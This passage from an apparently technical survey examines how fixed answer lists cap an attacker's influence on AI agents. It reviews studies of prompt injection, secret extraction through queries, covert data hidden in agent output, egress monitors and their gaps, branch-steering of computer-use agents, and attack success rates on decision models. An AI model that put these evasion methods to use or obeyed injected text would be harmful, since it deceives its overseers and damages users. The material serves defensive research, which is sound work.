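*Trident* puts free text behind a sealed handle, which keeps the text from the planner but doesn't shorten it. Whoever opens the text still receives up to 3,322 bits. If the email assistant forwards a sealed summary to a supplier, a hidden instruction in the summary can take effect when the supplier's own assistant reads it.

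### Secrets flowing out through replies

Capacity also limits how quickly an outsider can extract secrets from a system by questioning it. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) treat an attack on a language model as a series of attempts to learn a hidden value, such as the developer's instructions. They measure the mutual information between that value and everything the attacker sees in one reply.

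Suppose the secret has K equally likely values and the attacker will accept a chance ε of naming the wrong one. Fano's inequality then requires the replies to supply at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits in total. If no reply supplies more than I bits, the number of queries N must satisfy

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I.

To recover a random 128-bit key with a 10% chance of error, an attacker needs at least 114.2 bits of information. That takes at least 115 yes/no answers or 58 picks from four options, but a single 200-token reply can hold the whole key.

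The paper's headline bound, log₂(1/ε)/I, is simpler but fails for small secrets. If the secret is one bit and a yes/no answer reveals it without noise, one query is always enough, but the bound implies that ten are needed for an error rate of 0.1%.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. Attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers, or recover articles that the researchers had made a model unlearn. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's scores for each token needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen.

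When attackers adapted each query to the earlier replies, doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries they needed. Attackers who only paraphrased a fixed set of requests needed far more queries, and extra leakage barely helped them. Making the models' output less random reduced the leakage and slowed attacks.

These results support hiding probabilities and reasoning from outsiders, but every setting included a free-text answer, so they don't measure the effect of restricting answers to a fixed list. The leakage figures are also lower bounds estimated by a trained network, so an operator who relies on them may overestimate how many queries an attacker needs.

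### A private attribute in a single label

A short answer can leak as much as a long one if the secret is small. Whether a customer has heart disease is at most one bit of information, so any choice between two options can reveal it.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Jev, the typed decision model described earlier. Jev had to send each support request to billing, technical support or delivery. Its input combined the user's request with private information about a person. The attacker could write the request but couldn't see the private information or change the question or the three options.

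The attacker correctly inferred gender, age group, heart disease status and ethnicity in all 200 test cases for each attribute by watching only where the requests went. The first three attributes took two queries each, and ethnicity, which had three possible values, took six. Access to Jev's probabilities did not help the attacker, because the labels had already revealed all four attributes.

The same attack on NanoJev, a small open system, revealed nothing from labels alone. With probabilities, the attacker's inferences were right 73% of the time for gender and 68% for age group, but only 51% for heart disease, about the same as tossing a coin. The attacker made an inference about ethnicity in 80% of cases and was right in 43.5% of those, compared with 33% by chance. Hiding the probabilities would therefore have protected NanoJev's users in this test, but not Jev's.

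The attack stays within the cap, because two picks from three options carry up to 3.17 bits and the attacker needed only one bit. The same cap usefully protects a random 128-bit key, which would take at least 81 picks to identify with certainty. A fixed list can therefore slow the extraction of long secrets, but short ones have to be kept out of the model's input. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend giving the model as few sensitive fields as possible.

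### Capping or measuring free text

Some tasks need free text, and several methods try to control it without replacing it with a fixed list of choices. The method closest to a fixed list comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with a compromised server that smuggles out a model's weights inside its replies. Given the prompt and the random seed, nearly every token of an honest reply is predictable. A verifier can therefore accept only a small set S of replies, which limits the server to hiding at most log₂ |S| bits in each reply. If the verifier accepts two tokens at ten positions and only one at the other 190, a 200-token reply carries at most 10 hidden bits.

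This gives the same guarantee as a fixed list, but only against the server. It doesn't restrict the sender of a malicious email, because an honest server that follows an injected instruction produces the reply the verifier expects.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, starts from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. The method considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage and asks how much the next token would reveal about those changes. The exact mutual information is too hard to compute for a large model, so the researchers use

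GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

Here I is the identity matrix and τ sets the size of the random changes. The matrix J describes how the model's internal state shifts when the passage's embeddings shift, and W converts that state into scores for the next token. F describes how much a shift in the scores changes the resulting probabilities. A machine-checked proof shows that, as τ approaches zero, any amount by which the formula underestimates the true flow shrinks faster than τ.

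In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The method attributes 82 bits of flow to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest. This helps locate the attack, but the 82 bits aren't comparable with the 2 bits of a four-option list. The 82 bits depend on the chosen τ and describe small changes around one CV, while the list's 2-bit cap covers every possible message.

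The method ranks passages well. Across three test suites, it separated runs that broke a security policy from harmless ones better on average than GPT-5.5, at about a ninth of the cost. The small model Qwen 3 8B, shown only the three most influential passages, matched GPT-5.5's judgments of whole transcripts on two of the suites. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could also calculate the flows for much larger models with almost no loss of accuracy, so the method may be usable with closed models.

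A score near zero does not prove that a passage had no influence. In another of the researchers' examples, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that left out a home address, and the method assigned the address no flow. But Xu and colleagues proved that the score also approaches zero when a model becomes very confident, even if the passage decides the answer. In their example, the score's main component is less than one millionth, yet a larger change to the input reverses the output. The method is therefore weakest on the short, confident decisions that a fixed list produces, such as a near-certain choice of "escalate".

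Their own tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention alone doesn't show whether an input affected the output, because a model can attend strongly to a passage without using it, and a passage that gets almost no attention can still decide the output. The researchers therefore trained the tool on labelled examples and chose a threshold that should miss at most 1% of the inputs that affect the output. On code from projects it had not seen, the tool missed about 1% of them and ruled out 44% to 66% of the inputs that had no effect.

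That would spare an agent many needless restrictions, but the 1% is an average over calls that resemble the labelled ones, and an attacker can deliberately write an unusual message. The tool also doesn't limit how much information an input contributes once it has been found to matter.

### Removing hidden data from outgoing text

An egress monitor checks everything an agent sends and rewrites it to destroy hidden signals. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes one with ten stages for text. Early stages delete invisible characters and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets. Later stages standardise spacing, punctuation and synonyms, so that a choice between two equivalent words no longer conveys anything. The monitor also keeps a data budget for each destination and counts suspicious text against it as if the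 text carried as much data as it could. For base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and symbols, that is 6 bits per character.

To test the monitor, Metere built programs that hid random bits in messages and others that tried to recover them. The mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits gives the remaining capacity. With every stage active, this capacity fell to zero for all the text encodings tested. By default, the monitor only logs some kinds of suspicious text, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. With this setting, capacity fell by 60.2% on average, and data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or base64 got through in full, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

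Metere works for the company behind the monitor. The result of zero covers only the encodings tested, and another encoding may survive all ten stages. A fixed list doesn't depend on knowing the encodings in advance, because the receiver gets one of k values whatever the sender tries. Neither method removes the last bit, as Metere points out, since an agent can always signal something by sending a message or staying silent.

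For images, the monitor does limit one signal to a fixed number of bits, as a list of choices would. An agent could signal through the overall brightness of each picture. Removing that signal completely would ruin the pictures, so the monitor rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which limits the signal to log₂ 8, or 3 bits per image.

Text can't be rounded like a number without losing something the reader needs. The monitor is meant to preserve a message's meaning when it rewrites it, so a plainly worded request for the next assistant to approve a payment can survive every stage.

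## How far attackers control the choice in practice

The cap of log₂ k bits limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but it doesn't show how often an attempt succeeds. In 2026 several research teams measured success rates for agents that follow a plan written in advance and for typed decision models. Attackers got the outcome they wanted in anywhere from under 2% to over 99% of cases, depending on the system and the test.

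### Steering an agent down a permitted branch

A computer-use agent works through the same screens as a person, using a vision model to read screenshots and then clicking and typing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner has to write its whole program before it sees the screen, so it prepares for many situations. The average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined model compares the description with a condition the planner wrote, such as "the login page is open", and an ordinary interpreter takes the matching branch.

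This design guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that only the planner determines which functions can run, in what order and under what conditions. An injected command to email a password has no effect if the plan contains no such step. But the guarantee doesn't cover the values that pass through the plan. In branch steering, an attacker tricks the system into taking a path that the plan permits and the attacker wants. Suppose a plan buys an item if the price is at most $50 and otherwise stops. A seller who can make the vision model misread the price can control which branch runs without adding anything to the plan.

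The planner fixes the set of choices when it writes the program's branches, but the set is large. In an average program, about 24 of the 40 branches depend on a quarantined model's output. If each of these is a yes/no test that runs once, they can carry up to 24 bits, although many are fallbacks that never run. The vision model also supplies click coordinates, and on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, one pair can carry another 21 bits. The same click may open a tab or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer, so a rule about payments can't be tied to a particular click.

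Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of checking the vision model's answers. The first compared them with the underlying structure of the web page. It flagged 6 of 10 attack runs and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The second had an independent vision model look at the same screenshot. It flagged 5 of 10 attack runs and raised false alarms on 3 of 17 harmless tasks. These samples are small, and each check was tested against a different version of the attack. A further attack, aimed at the vision model itself, got past both checks.

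Some goals are much harder to reach by branch steering than others. Sending the agent to a malicious website takes one false answer at a routine step that many plans contain. Diverting a bank transfer takes at least two false answers that are consistent with each other, and it works only if the user is logged in and has already asked for a transfer.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 attack configurations on each of two agents, using a new suite of 101 tasks that range from bank transfers to warehouse logistics. 67 attacks (90.5%) succeeded against a standard agent, which looks at the screen before deciding each step, and 65 (87.8%) succeeded against the agent with the fixed plan.

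Most of these attacks were designed to work within a plan, so the small difference doesn't mean fixed plans are useless. On an older suite, in which attackers try to introduce new actions, the fixed plan alone stopped all 51 attacks.

### Limiting what each branch may do

Zingrillo and colleagues also built a defence, COBRA, which limits what the agent can do once it has taken a branch. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner lists the websites, operations and values that the user's request permits on each branch. Ordinary programs then check every outgoing web request and tool call against the list for the current branch. They check the request that a click triggers because the meaning of the click itself may be unclear. If the branch permits a payment of $40, for example, the program blocks a request to pay $80. If the plan needs an important value that no trusted source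 supplies, such as a delivery address, the planner asks the user for it before the run starts.

COBRA stopped all 199 attack configurations in the full suite, some of which the two earlier agents could not run. When the researchers turned off the protection that each attack was meant to test, 174 succeeded. COBRA kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's success rate on clean tasks and blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 clean runs.

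These results depend on the planner writing the right limits. The researchers worked out the correct limits by hand for 30 cases, and the planner's limits behaved correctly in 28. In one of the other two, they blocked a legitimate operation, and in the other they allowed an unauthorized one.

On four other suites, COBRA stopped 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. In 13 of the 23 it missed, the agent made the same tool call it would make for a legitimate task, and the harm happened inside a compromised server. Two more depended on the meaning of free text in a permitted request, and the other eight were types that COBRA isn't designed to stop.

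COBRA also needs an approved description of the operations that each website offers. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In one of the four suites, 14 attacks misused a site that the agent was allowed to visit, and all 14 succeeded when COBRA had no description of the site.

COBRA doesn't check whether a branch condition is true, so an attacker can still choose the branch, just as a sender can choose among the email assistant's four options. COBRA also doesn't count how often the agent repeats a permitted operation.

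### From 3.5% to 37% on the same model

Researchers have tested typed decision models more often, and version 1.13 of Jev appears in several studies with very different results.

Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, reconstructed 510 situations in which an agent has just read a tool result containing an attacker's request. Jev chose the next action from three options, usually finishing the user's task, using the same tool again, or using the tool the attacker wanted. It chose the attacker's tool in 9 cases (1.8%). A version of the attacks strengthened for chat models never succeeded. The researchers then gave the attacker 24 more attempts per case, with Jev's probabilities as feedback. Success rose to 18 cases (3.5%), counting only those in which Jev picked the attacker's tool in at least three of five fresh calls.

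*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. It tested seven models on 240 records from 16 tasks, such as routing complaints and classifying contract clauses, with two to nine options per task. The attacker could add text to one field of a record but could not change the original text, the question or the options. Each wrong option became the target in turn, which gave 990 attacks per model. The rates below count only decisions the model got right before the attack.

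| Model | Correct without attack | Targeted success rate | Average share of wrong options reached per record | Records where every wrong option was reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 36.9% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 41.2% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 64.6% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 58.5% |
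| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost between 0.2 and 2 cents.

If an attacker adds a new fact to a record, the changed decision may be correct. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) therefore allowed only comments that added no facts. The comments also could not contradict the record, change the question, tell the model what to answer or claim any authority, and the model saw a label marking each one as external. The comments still turned 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7%) into wrong ones. A separate model checked the successful comments and found that 65 of the 75 cases followed all the rules, or 30.1% of the 216 decisions. Asking Jev the same question again without comments changed only 1.4% of its answers. On five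 other models, the comments changed 47% to 67% of correct decisions.

The rule about facts greatly affects the results. In the same study, an earlier attack that was free to invent facts changed 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions, but its additions that passed the check changed only 10.9%.

The three studies of Jev 1.13 differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Decisions | What the attacker could change | Most queries per attack | What counted as success | Success rate |
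|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | An agent's next action | Part of a tool result | 25 | The attacker's option, in at least 3 of 5 fresh calls | 3.5% |
| Birur and colleagues | 16 sorting and judging tasks | Text added to one field | 256 | One chosen wrong option | 36.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Reading questions and review ratings | Up to 10 comments without new facts | 100 | Any clearly wrong answer | 34.7% |

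The rate in the first row is low partly because the user had made a clear request and the attacker's tool usually had nothing to do with it. The other two studies included much closer judgments. They also counted successes differently. If a record has eight wrong options and an attacker can reach only one, the second study would record one success in eight attacks, while the third would record the decision as lost.

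*JevAdvBench* (2026) reports an even higher rate, 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, but some of its attacks reorder the options or add new ones that resemble the right answer. An attacker can't do this if a trusted party fixes the list in advance.

On a sample from *JevAdvBench*, a single attempt changed 13.1% of decisions, but an attacker who could adapt changed 43.2%. *FlipJev* (2026), which also studies attacks on decision models, warns that a fixed collection of attacks measures resistance only to strategies already known. A low rate of changed decisions on such a collection is therefore weak evidence of safety.

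### Which decisions are easy to steer

Wu and Lim looked for what their 18 successful attacks had in common. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases where the safe options had led the attacker's by at most 0.1 in probability before the attacker adapted. Where the lead was larger, the attack succeeded in 4 of the 29 cases where the attacker had written most of the tool result, and in 1 of the 468 where the attacker's text was part of a longer result. This pattern is only suggestive, since 14 of the 18 successes involved the same attacker goal.

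Attackers' success also depends on the type of question. In tests by Birur and colleagues, both versions of Jev gave the attacker's answer in 3% to 9% of attacks on three tasks where the original text largely settles the answer, such as choosing which team should handle a complaint. On another task, identifying which of five files a programmer had changed to fix a reported bug, attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time on every model, perhaps because a bug report rarely rules out the other files. The bug-fixing agent described earlier relies on a similar judgment. Wang and colleagues found Jev weakest on questions about long stories, where attacks changed 59.7% of its correct decisions, compared with 17.6% on yes/no reading questions.

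Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. Both clef and gpt-6-luna answered about 95% of clean records correctly, but targeted attacks against them had success rates 19 percentage points apart. Upgrades can also introduce new weaknesses. Jev 1.14 resisted 107 attacks that worked on version 1.13, but 57 others worked only on 1.14.

### Converting reachable answers into bits

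These results can also be expressed in bits. Take a record with five options, and suppose an attacker can force r of the four wrong ones. The attacker can also get the right answer by adding nothing, so 1 + r outcomes are available and the influence is

log₂(1 + r) bits.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, this is the min-capacity of the channel from the added text to the answer.

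On average, attackers got Jev 1.14 to choose 36.9% of the wrong options. On a record with five options, that would be about 1.5 of the four wrong ones. Adding the correct option makes about 2.5 possible answers, which gives log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. With gpt-6-luna, attackers reached 90.7% of the wrong options, or about 3.6 of the four, which gives about 2.2 bits. The maximum for either model with five options is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

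This conversion is only an illustration, because the tested lists had two to nine options and the results varied with the length of the list. On records with at least five wrong options, attackers could steer the model to each wrong option in 2 of 105 cases with Jev 1.14 and in 66 of 103 with gpt-6-luna.

Converting an average share to bits also hides differences between records. If attackers could force either all or none of the wrong options on each five-option record, Jev 1.14's 36.9% would convert to an average of about 0.86 bits per record instead of 1.3. For gpt-6-luna, the same assumption gives 2.1 bits instead of 2.2.

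The shares themselves are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that an option is out of reach.

The calculation also assumes that the original record stays in place and the attacker only adds to it. But a stranger who writes to the email assistant controls the whole message. The sender can get an escalation by falsely reporting a burst pipe, as in the earlier example, and can get any of the other three options by making up a message that fits it. The sender therefore has close to the full 2 bits of influence over an accurate model, even one that ignores every injected command. Resistance to injection still matters for the office, because it prevents a sender from using injected commands to get a different option from the one the message deserves.

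### One model behind two interfaces

Birur and colleagues attacked gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's decision service and through an ordinary chat interface with an instruction to reply with a single letter. Both produced one option from the same list, so the answers were equally limited.

Through the decision service, attackers got their chosen wrong option 88.2% of the time and could reach every wrong option on 77.2% of records. Through the chat interface, the figures were 76.5% and 45.2%. They fell further, to 59.9% and 33.1%, when the model reasoned at length before answering.

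The researchers can't say which feature of the interfaces caused the difference. The decision service may add its own hidden instructions and training, and it shows the model the names of the options. It also gives attackers finer feedback, because it returns probabilities to two decimal places, while the researchers had to estimate the chat model's probabilities from nine sampled answers. The only evidence that both interfaces use the same model is that they report the same model name.

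Attacks prepared for one interface transferred poorly to the other. Text from the decision service worked only 28.0% of the time when replayed through chat, compared with 76.5% for attacks prepared for chat. An operator who tests a system with attacks borrowed from elsewhere could greatly underestimate the risk.

### Defences for decision models

The simplest defence is to warn the model about untrusted text or to mark where that text begins and ends. Wang and colleagues tested four such methods against the 75 successful attacks on Jev, and each method blocked between 41% and 57% of them. When the attacker could adapt to the defence, the number of successful attacks fell by only 24% to 38%.

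Another option is to send answers below a confidence threshold to a person. Birur and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.85. On four of the seven models, including both versions of Jev, attackers could turn at most 4.9% of the correct decisions that passed the threshold into wrong answers that also passed. The share was about one in five on decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5.

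Attackers can also exploit a confidence threshold. Attacks that failed to change the answer often still lowered the model's confidence, pushing between 66% and 91% of the confident decisions under attack below 0.85. If the email assistant escalates every uncertain answer, a sender who can't get the option they want may still fill the reviewers' queue.

The seven models had many weaknesses in common, so a second model might miss the first one's mistakes. In 641 cases, all seven answered correctly before the attack. Attackers fooled at least one model in every one of these cases, and all seven in 72 of them. However, the researchers prepared separate text for each model and did not test whether one text could fool several at once, as an attacker would need to do to get past a vote among models.

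Wang and colleagues propose the Provenance Gate, which has the model decide again without the comments from unauthorized sources and uses that answer, so it doesn't need to judge the untrusted text. If the comments would have changed the decision, the gate reports this. It blocked all 75 attacks on Jev and all 225 on the other five models, and it needs at most one extra query.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same input and every comment is labeled correctly, the gate's output can't depend on outsiders' comments. Those comments then have zero bits of influence on the decision, and an attacker gains nothing by adapting. The gate still accepts new facts from authorized sources. In a test with 18 records, it held back none of these legitimate changes on Jev but 45.5% of them on the smallest model, which often misclassified a new fact as an attempt to change the question.

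The gate doesn't protect against an attacker who writes directly into the trusted record or takes over an authorized source. It also blocks valid corrections from outsiders unless an authorized reviewer passes them on. Most importantly, it works only if the trusted record contains enough information to decide the question. A support desk's account data may be enough, with customers' comments as a supplement. The email assistant has no such record, because the stranger's message is what it has to sort.

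## Why a few bits can still do great harm

Neither the cap of log₂ k bits nor an attacker's success rate depends on how much harm the chosen option can do. Suppose a model can approve or reject a $50,000 transfer, and can also open a letter with one of 100 polite greetings. The choice of greeting can carry 6.6 bits and the approval only 1. But an attacker who controls the greeting can at most make the letter sound stiff, while one who controls the approval can steal $50,000.

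Leaked secrets differ in the same way. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, by Jamroga and Tabatabaei, gives the example of banks that ask telephone callers for their mother's maiden name. A customer who blogs about an ancestor may reveal that ancestor's surname. This is probably harmless if the ancestor is her grandmother but dangerous if it is her mother, and the names alone don't show which case applies. The paper therefore judges a leak by the damage it allows, and calls a system effectively secure if attackers have no strategy that is certain to defeat its purpose. This standard is lenient. In the paper's model, the mother has one of two possible names. If both are equally likely, a thief who has learned nothing useful can still guess right half the time, yet the system counts as secure.

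### An attacker who always wants the same answer

Min-capacity measures how much better than chance a sender does at obtaining a randomly assigned option, but a fraudster wants "approve" every time. If a model answers "approve" to every request, its min-capacity is zero because no message can change the answer, yet the fraudster always succeeds. If a saboteur trained the model to behave this way, min-capacity doesn't include the saboteur's influence, because it measures only the influence of the requests.

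Clarkson and Schneider use suppression to measure how much information about the correct output is lost. It detects some of these failures, including the broken model that ignored its input. But if 99 in 100 requests should be approved, a model that approves every request loses only 0.08 bits, even though the one it should have rejected may be the $50,000 fraud.

Suppression can be zero even when every answer is wrong. Clarkson and Schneider point out that no program can lose information about a correct output that never varies. If every request deserves rejection, a model that approves them all therefore has zero suppression as well as zero capacity. A model that always gives the opposite of the correct answer also has zero suppression, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it, but a planner that doesn't correct for the swap will carry out every wrong answer.

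The gain-function theorem doesn't help against this fraudster either. With two options, its counterpart for influence can allow an average gain of up to $100,000, twice the amount at stake. The theorem also gives the same ratio for a $50 transfer as for a $50 million one, because multiplying every gain by a constant doesn't change it.

When gains represent money, Alvim and colleagues suggest subtracting the attacker's expected gain without the output from the expected gain with it. An attacker can compare this difference with the cost of the attack. But the difference can grow without limit if the gains can, so the researchers had to restrict how widely gains vary before defining a maximum. An operator who wants a limit in dollars likewise has to start from the amounts at stake, because the number of bits doesn't determine them.

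### A limit on the loss

Let L(y) be the cost to the operator of option y for a particular request, and let y* be the right option, meaning the one with the lowest cost. If an attacker steers the answer to y, the added loss is L(y) − L(y*). No option costs more than the worst one, so

added loss ≤ max L(y) − L(y*).

This limit doesn't depend on k. Adding 100 harmless greetings to the approve/reject list raises the cap from 1 bit to 6.7 bits but leaves the largest possible loss at $50,000. The limit also covers the model that always approves, and it covers a model that picks at random because an average loss can't exceed the largest one. It holds only if the planner does nothing except carry out the chosen option.

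A shop's refund desk might give its quarantined model four options: deny, escalate, refund $20 and refund $5,000. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to handle an escalated request, which costs the shop $5, and then pays the correct amount. A customer who receives too little disputes the decision, which costs the shop $200 on top of the money it owes. The costs of each option are then:

| Option | Shop owes nothing | Shop owes $20 | Shop owes $5,000 |
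|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | $0 | $220 | $5,200 |
| Escalate | $5 | $25 | $5,005 |
| Refund $20 | $20 | $20 | $5,200 |
| Refund $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Worst option minus right option | $5,000 | $4,980 | $200 |

The answer carries at most 2 bits in every column, but the most a wrong answer can add to the loss ranges from $200 to $5,000. If the desk removes the $5,000 refund from the list, the cap falls only from 2 bits to 1.58, while the largest added loss in any column falls from $5,000 to $200.

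The table lists the shop's losses, not the attacker's gains, because the two can be quite different. In the last column, a hostile model that denies a valid claim costs the shop an extra $200, but nobody receives that money. In *Adversary Gain vs. Defender Loss in Quantified Information Flow*, Mardziel, Alvim and Hicks (2014) criticise leakage measures for assuming that gain and loss are always equal.

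### A thousand refund requests

If the costs of separate requests add up, the limit on the total cost is the sum of the limits for each request. A fraudster who sends 1,000 requests when the shop owes nothing can take up to 1,000 × $5,000, or $5 million, through answers that carry at most 2,000 bits in total.

Now suppose ordinary code limits automatic refunds to $10,000 a day and changes any refund that would exceed the limit to "escalate". If all 1,000 requests arrive on one day, the fraudster does the most damage by getting two large refunds and having the other 998 requests escalated. The loss is $10,000 for the refunds plus $4,990 for the escalations (998 × $5), or $14,990. The model's answers can still carry 2,000 bits, but the possible loss has fallen by more than 99%.

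A daily cap limits only how fast the shop can lose money. If the same requests arrive over ten days, 100 a day, the loss can reach $104,900 unless someone notices and stops the fraud. The reviewers also need protection, because 998 escalations would take them about 166 hours.

### Bits of unequal worth

*When Not All Bits Are Equal*, by Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider, formalizes the idea that some bits of a secret matter more than others. It divides a secret into fields and assigns a worth to every set of fields, which can represent the benefit to the attacker or the damage to the owner. The worth can't be negative, and a set of fields must be worth at least as much as any part of it. In one example, a bank record contains a ten-digit PIN and a ten-digit telephone number. If the digits are random, leaking either one reveals 33.2 bits, but the PIN is worth much more.

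One of their measures, W-vulnerability, assumes that the attacker guesses the set of fields f with the highest expected worth:

W-vulnerability = max_f p(f) × ω(f).

Here p(f) is the chance of guessing the contents of f correctly and ω(f) is the value of those contents. Suppose the PIN is worth $1,000 and the telephone number $1. Before any leak, the attacker's best option is to guess the PIN, with an expected gain of a hundred-thousandth of a cent. The expected gain rises to $1 if the attacker learns the telephone number and to $1,000 if the attacker learns the PIN. The ordinary measure of vulnerability is the special case in which only the complete secret has any value.

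The theory is about secrets, but an operator can price a list of options in much the same way, as in the refund table. Each price has to include the cost of what the option leads to. In the paper, a postcode, birth date and gender that together identify someone 60% of the time should be worth at least 60% as much as the person's identity. By similar reasoning, "escalate" should be priced above $5 if reviewers sometimes approve false claims. If they wrongly pay $5,000 on one false claim in 100, each escalated false claim costs an average of $55 ($5 plus 1% of $5,000). The 998 escalations in the example would then cost about $54,900, more than five times the daily cap on automatic refunds.

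Adding up the harm each answer could do alone can also underestimate the total, because some answers are more harmful in combination. An encrypted file and its key, for example, are worth little unless someone has both. A refund desk would have this problem if one option changed a customer's bank account number and another issued a refund. Each might do little harm alone, but together they could send the customer's money to a thief.

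### From wrong decisions to damage

Most tests of decision models stop when the model gives its answer. In *Poisoned into Action*, Wu, Chang and Yan (2026) also tested what Jev 1.13's answers led to in two simulated workflows. In one, the model could send an original document, send a redacted version or deny the request. In the other, it could close a security incident as harmless, queue it for investigation or escalate it as urgent. An ordinary program with no access to the right answer carried out each choice on a set of test files, and a separate program then checked the files.

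This let the researchers distinguish wrong actions from security violations. Escalating a harmless incident is wrong, but it isn't a violation because it makes nobody less safe. Leaving an urgent incident in the ordinary queue is both wrong and a violation.

The researchers ran each workflow's ten tasks three times per condition, for 60 runs in each condition. The attacker's text gave a false meaning for a code that the model needed to interpret. Without an attack, all 60 actions were correct.

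| Where the false text appeared | Wrong actions | Security violations |
|---|---|---|
| In a document found by the system's own search | 5 | 5 |
| In the same document, added with a second one meant to help the search find it | 1 | 1 |
| In a note beside the trusted facts | 10 | 0 |
| In the developer's instructions | 60 | 30 |

The note caused twice as many wrong actions as the single document but no violations, so ranking attacks by changed decisions alone would wrongly rate the note as more harmful. The last row describes a much stronger attacker who can edit the developer's instructions, which outsiders shouldn't be able to do. The false text reached the model in all 60 runs with the single document and 57 runs with the pair, so most exposures did no damage.

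In a separate test, giving the model a correct explanation of the code also reduced wrong actions, from 119 in 120 runs to 55 when the false text was present. But they fell from 60 to zero even when the false text was absent, so most of the improvement came from the model having the information it needed. Wu and colleagues warn against counting this improvement as protection against attacks.

The researchers then added a gate that removed each low-trust source in turn, repeated the search and asked the model again. The gate allowed an action only if the model gave the same answer every time. It blocked the one violation caused by the pair of documents, but it also blocked 10 of the 59 correct actions in those runs and 16 of the 60 correct actions without an attack. In 12 of those 16 cases, the search had found no low-trust source, and the gate treated having nothing to remove as a failed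 check. Fixing this raised correct actions without an attack from 44 to 56 and did not change the results under attack.

These counts come from only 20 tasks, which the researchers had used during development, and none of their three planned comparisons was statistically significant. The study is more useful for what it measures than for its exact rates. It also doesn't count a blocked action as a violation, although blocking an action could delay the response to a real incident and cause harm.

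### Writing a list that limits the loss

As with an oracle's list of answers, every option should be acceptable even when it is the wrong choice. If one isn't, the operator has to change or remove it, because removing other options won't reduce the largest possible loss.

Ordinary code should limit the size and number of actions. For example, the refund desk can look up each order in the shop's own records, refund no more than the customer paid, and allow one automatic refund per order. A sender who never bought anything then gets no money from either refund option. The desk also needs a limit for each customer, because one attacker could otherwise use up the daily total and leave honest customers waiting.

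The list of choices needs a safe default for when an answer is invalid, confidence is low or a request exceeds a cap. Doing nothing isn't always safe. Refusing to release a document may only inconvenience someone, but ignoring a security incident can give an intruder more time. An attacker can often trigger the default on purpose, so designers need to estimate the harm it could do, as they would for any other option.

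Irreversible options should require a person's approval. The reviewer should see trusted facts, such as the order and any earlier refunds, before reading the customer's story, because that story may be the attack. Sometimes the operator can instead make an action reversible, for example by delaying a refund for a day so that staff have time to cancel it.

A list of only harmless options may leave out the most helpful action, such as the immediate refund that a customer with a valid $5,000 claim would prefer. The shop can still pay that customer if large refunds are off the list, because the model can escalate the claim to a person at a cost of $5. Automatic refunds would save that $5 on each valid large claim, so one stolen $5,000 refund would cancel the savings from about 1,000 valid claims.

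Requiring approval works less well when no one can respond in time. If an intruder takes over a company's computer at night, waiting until morning for approval may do more harm than disconnecting the wrong machine. The operator could then let the model choose a limited version of the action, such as disconnecting one machine for an hour, at most three times a night. If even the limited version could do unacceptable harm, an answer based on untrusted text should not be enough to trigger it.

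## What the restriction costs in capability

The cap of log₂ k bits applies to honest senders as well as attackers. An accurate bug report can affect the planner's next step only through the answer it leads to, so a short list of answers also limits how much the planner can learn from it.

### How often a short answer is enough

Suppose a task has m possible actions, only one of them is right, and the planner has no reason to prefer any of them. It receives one of k answers and then acts. It can link each answer to only one action, so it can take at most k different actions. The right action is among those k with a probability of at most k/m. Therefore

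chance of success ≤ k/m.

This is the earlier limit on guessing, applied to a planner whose chance of success without an answer is 1/m. A planner that picks its actions at random can't exceed this limit, because its success rate is an average of the rates for fixed rules that map answers to actions.

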